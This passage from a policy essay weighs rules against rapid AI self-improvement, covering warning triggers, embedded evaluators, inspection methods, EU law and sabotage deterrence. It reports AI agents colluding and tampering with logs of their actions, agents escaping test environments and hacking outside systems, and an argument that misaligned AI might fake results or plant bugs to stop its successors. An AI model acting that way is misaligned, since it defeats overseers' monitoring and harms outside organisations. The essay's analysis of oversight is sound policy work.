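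Faster progress leaves regulators less time to detect a warning sign and respond. In the earlier calculation of an intelligence explosion, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. The fourth doubling, which ends about 12.5 months after full automation, is the first to take less than 2.25 months, half the original time. Progress passes ten times today's pace at about 17 months. Regulators would therefore have less than five months after this warning sign to receive the figures, confirm them and enforce the response. With quarterly reports, they could lose three of those months before seeing the sign. If each doubling took half as long as the last, they would have only about seven weeks in total.

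Anthropic's experience suggests that such delays are realistic. Its November announcement came almost four months after the models that METR thought might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Triggers are therefore least effective when self-improvement is fastest and society most needs them.

A lower threshold would catch more cases, but it would revive the dispute about probability, because people who agree to have a trigger could still disagree about where to set it. Suppose the lower threshold raised detection from 50% to 80% and false alarms from 10% to 40%. People who put the probability of rapid self-improvement above 20% would prefer the lower threshold, while those who put it below 20% would prefer the original.

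Frequent testing can also raise the chance of a false alarm. The 10% chance used here covers the whole life of the rule. If each quarterly test had a 10% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in two years would be 57%. With detection still at 50%, the break-even probability would rise to about 23%, which is worse than for the permanent rule. More frequent tests are worthwhile only if they catch enough additional real cases or someone checks the alarms before the expensive response begins.

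Checking a warning sign takes time, so lawmakers could set responses of different strengths. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for milder measures. A company's first alarming report could automatically bring in outside evaluators and stop any expansion of automated research, with a full pause only if the warning is confirmed. Companies could also report after every doubling in efficiency, so that reports come more often as progress speeds up. For the fastest cases, combining a trigger with a rule that is always in force, such as a waiting period, would be safer because the rule does not depend on anyone noticing a warning sign.

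### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Lawmakers have another reason to settle triggers early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know who will come out ahead. For example, an insurer won't sell a homeowner coverage for a lightning strike that has already happened.

The paper's example is a race in which either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. The two could instead agree to take 5,000 each. The paper assumes that both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 to 10 units is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With even odds, each country would value the race as highly as a guaranteed 100 units, and an equal split would give each 50 times that amount.

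As one side pulls ahead, it demands more. On the same assumptions, these are the smallest guaranteed amounts that each side would accept:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Other side's minimum | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,017 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader stops accepting an equal split at odds of about 92%. Some agreement is still possible after that, but the gains from it keep shrinking.

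This result depends on both sides disliking risk. If each valued every unit equally, the even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half of the total, and neither would gain from sharing. A company or government that mainly wants to win may be closer to this case.

A rule that triggers a pause by the leading company has a similar structure, but it can work even if the companies are not risk-averse, because a pause also makes everyone safer. Suppose the leader would lose 60 units by pausing, while the added safety would be worth 40 units to each of two companies. If each has an even chance of leading, it expects to lose 30 units and gain 40, so both should agree to the rule. Once one company is clearly ahead, the rule would leave it 20 units worse off overall, so it has good reason to oppose it.

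The companies also need realistic expectations of their chances of leading. In this example, a company will agree only if it thinks its chance is below two thirds. If both companies put their own chance at 80%, each expects to lose 8 units and refuses, although they cannot both have an 80% chance. Overconfident developers may therefore reject a rule that would benefit them all.

Forethought acknowledges that early agreements can also be rash, because people make them before they understand what they are deciding. A side that becomes confident of winning has a strong incentive to break its promise. The paper suggests limiting agreements to certain resources or giving them an expiry date. An agreement on triggers could expire after a few years, which would let the parties revise thresholds that had proved too sensitive or too slow.

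## Whether such rules can be enforced

An agreed trigger achieves nothing if companies can ignore it. In the earlier loss table, the hedge prevents 400 units of harm if rapid self-improvement happens and wastes 5 if it does not, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 1.2%. That figure assumes that everyone obeys. If the rule delivers only a share e of its intended benefit, the formula becomes:

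Break-even probability = 5/(400e + 5)

| Share of intended benefit | Harm prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 1.2% |
| 61% | 245 | 2% |
| 25% | 100 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 40 | 11% |

The hedge was meant to win the agreement of people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen, but they are the first to stop gaining from it as enforcement weakens. Someone who puts the probability of rapid self-improvement at 20% gains if the hedge delivers more than 5% of its intended benefit, while someone who puts it at 2% gains only if the hedge delivers more than 61%.

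The table also assumes that the cost stays at 5 units however many companies cheat. If companies that ignore a rule also avoid its cost, costs and benefits shrink together and the break-even probability stays near 1.2%. The worst case for the hedge is a company that does all the paperwork but continues the dangerous research.

A rule can also increase harm by driving research towards less careful developers. Suppose it prevents 100 units of harm at careful developers but adds 120 at less careful ones. The loss then rises from 1000 to 1020 units if rapid self-improvement happens, and the country still wastes 5 units if it doesn't. Having no rule is better in both cases, so the hedge isn't justified however likely rapid self-improvement is.

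Inspection costs money too, but it can prevent enough additional harm to justify the expense. If spending 3 more units on inspection raised the harm prevented from 100 to 320, the break-even probability would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%.

### Research that outsiders cannot see

Regulators' knowledge of how companies use AI internally depends heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A doubled pace is part of Anthropic's own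 threshold for automated research, so the public version left out the most important uncertainty, which was whether the pace had doubled.

Details of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident also came out in stages, first in the company's announcement in July and then in an independent investigation in August. Chan and colleagues draw on both to describe a large group of agents that worked together when they were supposed to work separately, and that tried to tamper with records of their actions. Inspectors who rely on a company's logs therefore need logs that the company's AI systems cannot alter.

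Testing a finished model just before release would not have caught this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before release, and depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this proposal because it hopes to do such work itself, but the incident supports its argument.

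### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic accepted six METR staff as resident evaluators in October 2026 and gave them company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

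The earlier terms looked worse because they let Anthropic veto a METR review or redact any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their review of the company's assessment of misalignment. But Anthropic removed nothing from that review, which relied only on an internal risk report. METR's later study of the pace of research was heavily redacted, but it involved much deeper access, which exposes evaluators to more secrets that they cannot publish.

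METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold details that might help rival companies move faster. This is a reasonable aim for anyone who wants to slow the race.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces. Their tasks are narrower:

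- Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives it six people for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
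- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of these tasks involves measuring how fast AI is accelerating OpenAI's research. A regulator enforcing a limit on pace would learn about the company's models from this programme, but little about how fast its research is moving.

The terms also restrict what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

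OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff not on an approved list. No assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

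### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR has too few staff, and it has acknowledged that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Above all, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

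The last objection is the most serious. Chan and colleagues suggest two US agencies as models for auditors inside AI companies: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Neither agency needs a company's permission to inspect it. Banks must give examiners access to their records, and the nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down.

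Much of what bank examiners find also stays secret, but their agency can still act on it, which suggests that confidentiality is not the main problem. METR can only publish its findings, so each redaction limits the only power it has.

Legislators could fix this without making companies reveal trade secrets to competitors. A statute could give evaluators a right of entry that the company cannot revoke, pay them from an industry levy, and require them to send their full findings to a regulator, while still allowing redactions in the public version. The voluntary programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are useful preparation for such a law because they show what evaluators need to see and where companies resist.

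### Drawing a line that companies cannot step around

No simple test separates software that might improve itself from ordinary software, and companies have good reason to avoid meeting whatever definition a law uses. Uber grew in many cities by offering rides without meeting the legal definition of a taxi company, and an AI developer could do something similar. California's SB 27, for example, applies only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the law counted each company separately, a developer that spent $1.8 billion could split its research between two affiliates that spent $900 million each.

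Lawmakers can block that move by counting affiliates, and companies that share models, as one company. They can also base the rule on things that are hard to disguise, such as computing power, rather than on whether a system is "self-improving". But every measurable substitute, including pretraining loss, misses some of what matters.

Liability has an advantage here because courts apply it after an accident. A company cannot be sure in advance that restructuring will shield it from liability, since the jury will look at what the system did. The drawback is vagueness, which Weil criticizes in Hanson's eight conditions.

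### What inspectors could check

The most detailed study of how to check compliance is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide the problem into two questions. Inspectors must check that the work a developer declares is what it claims to be and follows the rules. They must also check that nobody is doing undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do this:

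| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
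| Sensors | Trusted computers check declared work, while power meters and similar devices show whether it accounts for the total | Unsolved technical problems, and inspectors need their own secure computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
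| Intelligence agencies | Each state gathers its own evidence | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If each of the last three independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, there would be a 66% chance that at least one caught it. These three also need relatively little preparation. The first three would reveal far more, but Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around them until engineers make substantial progress on the technology.

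The enforcement methods that are ready depend on people knowing about a violation and being willing to talk. This is a weakness in a hedge against rapid self-improvement, because fewer people need to know if AI systems do most of the research. A company could break a waiting period by letting its newest model run experiments overnight, with only a handful of staff aware of it. Governments that want enforceable limits on pace therefore have reason to fund the technical methods now, before automation reduces the number of people who could report a violation.

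Inspectors don't always have to catch the violation itself. Under nuclear agreements, states can treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of cheating. An AI rule could likewise make it an offence to block an inspection, since obstruction is much easier to prove than illegal research.

Monitoring devices in every large data centre might also leak trade secrets or give one government great power over its rivals and critics. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspection to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards would protect most researchers, but anyone trying to evade the rules would know how small to keep their projects to avoid inspection.

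### Progress below the threshold

The methods in the table work for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a project needs. These algorithms require no purchases that customs inspections or satellite images could reveal.

Suppose a dangerous training run now takes 10,000 chips for three months. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, then in about 15 months the same run will need only 1,000 chips. In the intelligence explosion calculated earlier, it would need 1,000 chips about 11 months after AI starts doing all the research, and about 20 chips after 17 months. Nobody could find a run on 20 chips by looking for large data centres.

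The first developer to achieve rapid recursive self-improvement will probably need a large data centre, because running millions of automated researchers takes a great many chips. Twenty chips might be enough to repeat someone else's result, but they could not run the workforce that found it. Inspecting large sites can therefore slow the first intelligence explosion, although it cannot stop imitators for long. The extra time is useful only if people use it to build defences that still work when many others have the same capability.

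Models with openly released weights shorten the interval. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that the best open models are four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies paused for six months while open developers continued at the same pace, the open models would catch up after four months and lead for the last two. Anyone with enough chips could then use them for AI research.

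Rules for open models are best applied before release, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Training an open model near the frontier takes a large cluster, just as training a closed one does, so inspectors can find the developer and check its work. Small firms usually rent their chips, and lawmakers could require cloud companies to report any customer whose use passes a set amount. That requirement would eventually stop working as more efficient algorithms let developers train with less computing power.

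### The European Union's research exemption

Europe may provide the first test of whether a general AI law reaches research inside companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On December 4 Bloomberg, relayed by Reuters, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

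Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that the tests met that description because the agents reached real systems. But the companies had meant to keep the tests isolated, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as a real-world test. The Commission could also argue that a model is in service if it already does a company's daily work.

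If the lawyers are right, the law applies only after the stage at which rapid self-improvement would happen. A better exemption would depend on containment. Ordinary research would continue as before, and tests that stay on an isolated network would remain exempt, but a test that reached outside systems would lose its exemption, whatever the company had intended.

Even if the Act applies, the penalties may be too small to deter violations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If it thought it had a 25% chance of being caught, it would expect to pay at most €75 million on average, which may be much less than a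 few months' lead is worth. The Commission's power to restrict access to the European market is a stronger threat, at least to companies that sell there.

### Countries that do not join

Hanson reports in *Foom Liability* that Yudkowsky supports near-miss damages only if they are enforced worldwide. In Yudkowsky's view, one system anywhere could escape control and overpower everyone, so a single country without the rule would leave the whole world exposed. Hanson's rule can be useful against a broader acceleration without worldwide enforcement, because a few companies do most of the leading research and applying the rule to them would cover most of the early risk.

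A national rule can also reach foreign developers. A US court can award damages against a Chinese company that injures Americans, and the victims can collect if the company has money or customers in the United States. The court can do little about a developer with neither. Weil has suggested a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, so that victims could collect from a developer in its home country.

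Such a treaty would have to go further than existing ones. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention lets a court refuse to enforce damages that exceed the victim's actual loss, and near-miss damages are designed to exceed it. Members of a new treaty would have to give up that right of refusal for AI cases. They could also refuse market access to developers from countries that stayed out. A government that runs its own AI programme would probably ignore these rules, since few states let foreign courts punish them.

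Limits on the pace of AI development are even harder to enforce, because a country that obeys alone may fall behind. Baker and colleagues point out that rivals have cooperated quickly after a scare, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. An AI accident could have the same effect. But states can sign an agreement quickly only if they already have ways to verify it, which is another reason to develop those methods early.

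### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

States could also restrain one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Because each state expects this response, none would try. Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) think sabotage is easy enough that states already deter one another in this way.

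The attraction of threatening to attack data centres is that the threat applies even to states that refuse every agreement. The governments making the threat also have strong reasons of their own to carry it out, whereas a regulator may hesitate to close a national champion.

Sabotage is a poor hedge, though, because a mistake could do so much harm. If, without rapid self-improvement, there is a 1% chance that a false alarm leads to a conflict with a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 10 units, twice that of the hedge in the worked example. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also say that defining the thresholds for each response has no purely technical solution.

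Deterrence also depends on detecting the project in time. A state can watch a rival build a data centre, but faster progress from better software on existing chips may not be visible from outside until it is well advanced. Rivals would then have to guess, and a state that expects to lose permanently if it waits may attack on weak evidence. The openness that Hendrycks and colleagues want would reduce this danger, but it requires nearly the same inspections as a treaty would.

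### Which hedges need the least enforcement

The main kinds of hedge differ greatly in what someone has to check:

| Hedge | What someone must check | What escapes most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger public defences | Nothing at AI companies | Attacks that the defences cannot withstand |
| Near-miss damages | Nothing until an outsider is hurt | Dangerous research with no outside victim |
| Compulsory insurance | Whether a developer has a sound policy | Developers outside the legal definition |
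| Reporting duties and triggers | Whether the company's figures are true and complete | Changes that the company calls minor |
| Waiting period | Which model is doing the research, day by day | Secret use of the newest model |
| Cap on research computing | What every large cluster is doing | Hidden or foreign clusters, and better algorithms |

Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids need the least enforcement, because a government can pay for them without the cooperation of any AI company. Among rules that bind developers, near-miss damages need the least enforcement, because victims and their lawyers look for violations at their own expense. Courts can compel a company to hand over its records, so no inspector has to understand the research while it is happening.

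Damages work best when harm reaches outsiders, but rapid self-improvement may not harm any outsiders when it begins. A waiting period applies at the right place and time, but today its enforcement would depend mostly on trusting the developer. In the worked example, a rule that was only a quarter effective would still be worthwhile for anyone who put the probability of rapid self-improvement above 4.8%. A legislature could therefore adopt a waiting period before inspection is reliable, if the rule does not push research towards more reckless developers. The quickest way to make the rule more effective would be to give legal powers to resident evaluators at the few leading companies, since evaluators already work inside two of them.

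## What follows if the risk or the cost has been misjudged

A rule may rest on bad estimates even if every developer obeys it. In the worked example, the hedge does better than no rule if the probability of rapid self-improvement is above 1.2%, and better than a ban if it is below 57%. The true probability may lie outside that range if lawmakers have misjudged the risk, and if they have misjudged the rule's cost or effect, the correct range is different and may not exist at all.

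Lawmakers who adopt the hedge against a danger that never existed waste 5 units, while those who reject it when the true probability is 20% give up an expected 76. A sceptic therefore has to show that the risk is tiny, not just exaggerated. An estimate of 20% would have to fall by a factor of more than 16 before the hedge stopped being worthwhile.

### If AI systems decline to improve themselves

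Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the usual argument about AI risk undermines one of its own conclusions, that AI will improve itself. People have reason to fear an AI more capable than they are because nobody knows how to ensure its goals match theirs. An AI that could build a better AI would face the same problem. Salib uses "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, so the argument doesn't require machines to have feelings.

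Suppose a company rewards an AI for every paper clip it makes. The AI may learn to pursue bending metal, because bending usually led to a reward. It could use the same rewards to train a more capable successor, but the successor might discover that casting is faster and pursue that instead. By the first system's standards, the successor would waste all the metal. The first system cannot copy its real goal into the successor, because nobody can find that goal among billions of parameters. Making exact copies of itself would avoid new training, but if each copy's goal was to do the bending itself, the copies would compete for the metal.

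Whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI could be dangerous, and aligning the improved AI with its creator's goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest, because most people can follow the argument about risk, a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that until someone does, progress will level off around human ability, at least if the AI systems have any say in it. He adds that a few such systems might cooperate more easily than rival companies do, for instance by showing one another their code.

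The obvious reply is that companies decide what their systems work on. By August 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, under human direction. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The AI did both without further guidance and showed no reluctance, though the new model was weak and hardly a replacement for it.

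Salib accepts much of this. He says people could improve AI using AI tools that have no model of their own goals, and could push AI past human ability themselves, including by running millions of human-level copies together. He also says his argument is no reason to avoid careful regulation.

Salib's argument works best for systems with strong goals that conflict with their owners' goals, and such systems would already be dangerous. He suggests that they might corrupt researchers' data, plant bugs or fake results to stop people from building their successors. A system that did this would be deceiving its owner, which is one of Hanson's eight conditions for extra damages. A system without such goals has no reason to refuse to help build its successor. The argument may justify a somewhat lower estimate of the risk, but not one sixteen times lower.

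### If experiments set the pace

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test but does not shorten the test. In Luuk's view, Archimedes was as able as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without the observations and mathematics of the intervening centuries.

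Luuk puts a limit on how much intelligence can help. Let i be a researcher's intelligence on a scale from 0 (guessing at random) to 1 (always choosing an idea that works), and let w be the share of available ideas that work. The chance of choosing a good one is i + (1 − i)w. If every test takes the same time, researcher 1 is faster than researcher 2 by this factor:

Speed-up = [i₁ + (1 − i₁)w] / [i₂ + (1 − i₂)w]

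For a superintelligent system at 0.9 and an ordinary researcher at 0.1, the formula gives:

| Share of ideas that work | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 9 |

The speed-up cannot exceed 9, the ratio of the two intelligence levels, and it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 in Luuk's simulations. Slow tests also set a minimum total time. An agent that always chose the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took 1 unit, and in 902 when each took 100.

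Luuk then sets out what a fast catastrophe would require:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns knowledge into control over something important.
5. Its knowledge and control are enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. It soon misuses them.

If the missing knowledge comes only from physical experiments, the third step takes months or years and the fast route fails.

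Luuk's argument is a good one against the idea that an AI could invent new weapons over a weekend, but it is much weaker against rapid self-improvement, because Luuk exempts purely digital work, where tests can be quick and run in parallel. Much of AI research is digital, although large training runs still take months. Luuk defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" as months to years. Years of AI progress could therefore happen in a few months and still count as slow, but a bill that takes two years to pass would come too late.

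The limit of 9 also depends on the value Luuk assigns to the ordinary researcher. With a value of 0.009 instead of 0.1, the limit is 100, and the simulated speed-up reached 55. Each simulated agent's intelligence stays the same, so the simulations leave out self-improvement.

If Luuk is right about the physical world, lawmakers should still hedge but might choose different rules. He would require several people to approve critical actions, keep dangerous knowledge in separate compartments and use physical keys that software cannot bypass. In the digital simulation, adding ten steps that needed authorisation cut the superintelligent system's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8. Such delays slow the most capable agents most, because those agents waste little time on bad ideas.

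Luuk thinks limiting intelligence is less useful because no operator can reduce a running system's intelligence in time if AI improves quickly, and controls have time to work if it improves slowly. But a waiting period or a cap on research computing takes effect before the next system exists, so nobody has to weaken one that is already running.

### If the danger is greater than assumed

Conitzer, a computer scientist who studies game theory, thinks nobody understands recursive self-improvement well enough to call it safe. In October 2026 he joined a working group organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with it. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer systems to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

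Conitzer concluded that people were imagining very different outcomes. One was a stronger version of today's AI that works mostly through computers. Another was AI that builds and runs its own factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. In a third, people would no longer understand what was happening and could give the AI about as much useful advice as a dog could give its owner about moving abroad. He knows of no good way to tell which is likely.

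Many safety researchers hope to use AI to solve alignment as capabilities rise. Conitzer calls relying on this a "Hail Mary", because people would still have to align the system that does the aligning, without knowing which outcome they were preparing for. He thinks it is better than nothing if self-improvement goes ahead anyway.

Conitzer's case casts doubt on the 1000 units of loss in the worked example. It doesn't supply a probability, and ignorance about the outcome doesn't make rapid self-improvement more likely. If rapid self-improvement would do three times as much harm under every policy, the hedge becomes easier to justify over having no rule, since it is better at any probability above 0.4%. But it becomes harder to justify over the ban, which is better than the hedge above 31% instead of 57%.

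He also asks what two rivals would do if each could start the process. Let d be the expected damage to each player when one of them starts, and let each player's benefit from starting be 1. If both start, the damage may double, or it may stay the same because one runaway system would already have done all the possible harm.

| Damage d | If damage doubles | If damage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
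| 1/4 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | Both start and lose | Both start and gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Each starts only if it expects the other to |

When both players start and end up worse off, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a fairly small charge for starting could solve it. Each player's own net gain from starting is only 1/4, so a charge above 1/4 would stop both. Charging each player for the damage to the other, which is 3/4, would be more than enough.

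Conitzer compares the bottom-right case to two neighbours who light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other may as well light some too, though both would be better off if neither did. Each needs confidence that the other will hold back, which inspections could provide. But inspections don't help much if the players badly underrate the damage, d. A company that believes d is 1/4 when it is really 3/2 will start unless a limit stops it.

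People who think the danger is very high also worry that a weak rule will make politicians feel they have dealt with the problem and never pass a ban. For someone certain that rapid self-improvement will happen, the expected loss from rejecting the hedge in the worked example would be 1000 − 700z, where z is the probability that rejection leads to a ban rather than to no rule. The hedge's expected loss is 600, so even this person should accept it unless z is above 57%. The hedge could also make a ban easier to adopt later, by putting inspectors and reporting systems in place.

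### Which way recent forecasts erred

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that their own unusually aggressive scenario had overestimated progress.

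| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
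| SWE-bench Verified, a software test | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |

*AI 2027* made quantitative predictions that were, overall, too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised that to 75%. Many readers had thought the forecast extreme, but it was closer to what happened than most moderate forecasts were.

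These results are a good reason to doubt the argument that the risk is near zero because AI abilities always disappoint. They are much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, because most of the forecasts concern test scores and revenue, which can rise quickly while people still direct the research. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

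Several of the wrong forecasts may also reflect a single mistake, since Todd says many of his own came from doubting that the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. Forecasters who have now corrected that mistake could overestimate progress next time. Trebling a 0.5% estimate of the risk would be enough to favour the hedge, but the forecasting record alone cannot show whether trebling is right.

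### If the rule becomes expensive

If the hedge costs 50 units instead of 5, its break-even probability rises from 1.2% to 11%. The ban also becomes more attractive by comparison, so the range in which the hedge is the best choice shrinks from both ends:

| Cost without rapid self-improvement | Hedge is the best choice between |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% and 57% |
| 50 | 11% and 54% |
| 100 | 20% and 50% |
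| 200 | 33% and 40% |
| 229 or more | Never |

A tenfold error still leaves the hedge worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk at 20%, but not for people who put it at 2%, whose support a compromise needs. With an error of about 45 times, the hedge is not worthwhile even at 20%.

Errors that large may sound unlikely, but critics of regulation often cite nuclear power and small aircraft as industries in which rules grew until they stifled the technology. J. Storrs Hall makes this case in the book *Where Is My Flying Car?*

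US reactors became far more expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s, as regulators added safety requirements, sometimes to plants already under construction. Utilities cancelled many orders and burned more coal, which causes air pollution that kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. But regulation was only part of the reason costs rose. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 to factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings had more than doubled by 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

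These findings don't rule out safety rules as a partial cause, since changing a design halfway through construction also creates more work for engineers and supervisors. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found much milder cost increases in many other countries and falling costs in some, including South Korea. Critics replied that their figures left out interest during construction, which adds a lot to the cost when a project runs late. Still, the differences between countries suggest that costs depend heavily on how a government regulates and how an industry builds, not just on whether safety rules exist.

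The small-aircraft industry is a closer parallel to Hanson's rule because its complaint was about lawsuits. US manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 private and business aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production.

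However, output never returned to close to its 1978 level, which suggests that liability was not the only cause. Recession, high interest rates and a large stock of durable used planes also reduced sales. Liability may not have improved safety either. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft was old enough for its manufacturer to be exempt, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue. That effect should be weaker for near-miss damages when the victims are bystanders, who have little control over the AI that harms them.

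Aircraft makers faced claims over every plane still flying, including those built decades earlier. AI companies replace their models much faster, so they would build up less liability for old products, except for models with open weights that people keep using. The slow correction is more worrying, since sixteen years passed between the peak in production and the new law. A hedge with an expiry date would force lawmakers to look at its actual cost much sooner.

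### Delay, incumbents and the power to halt rivals

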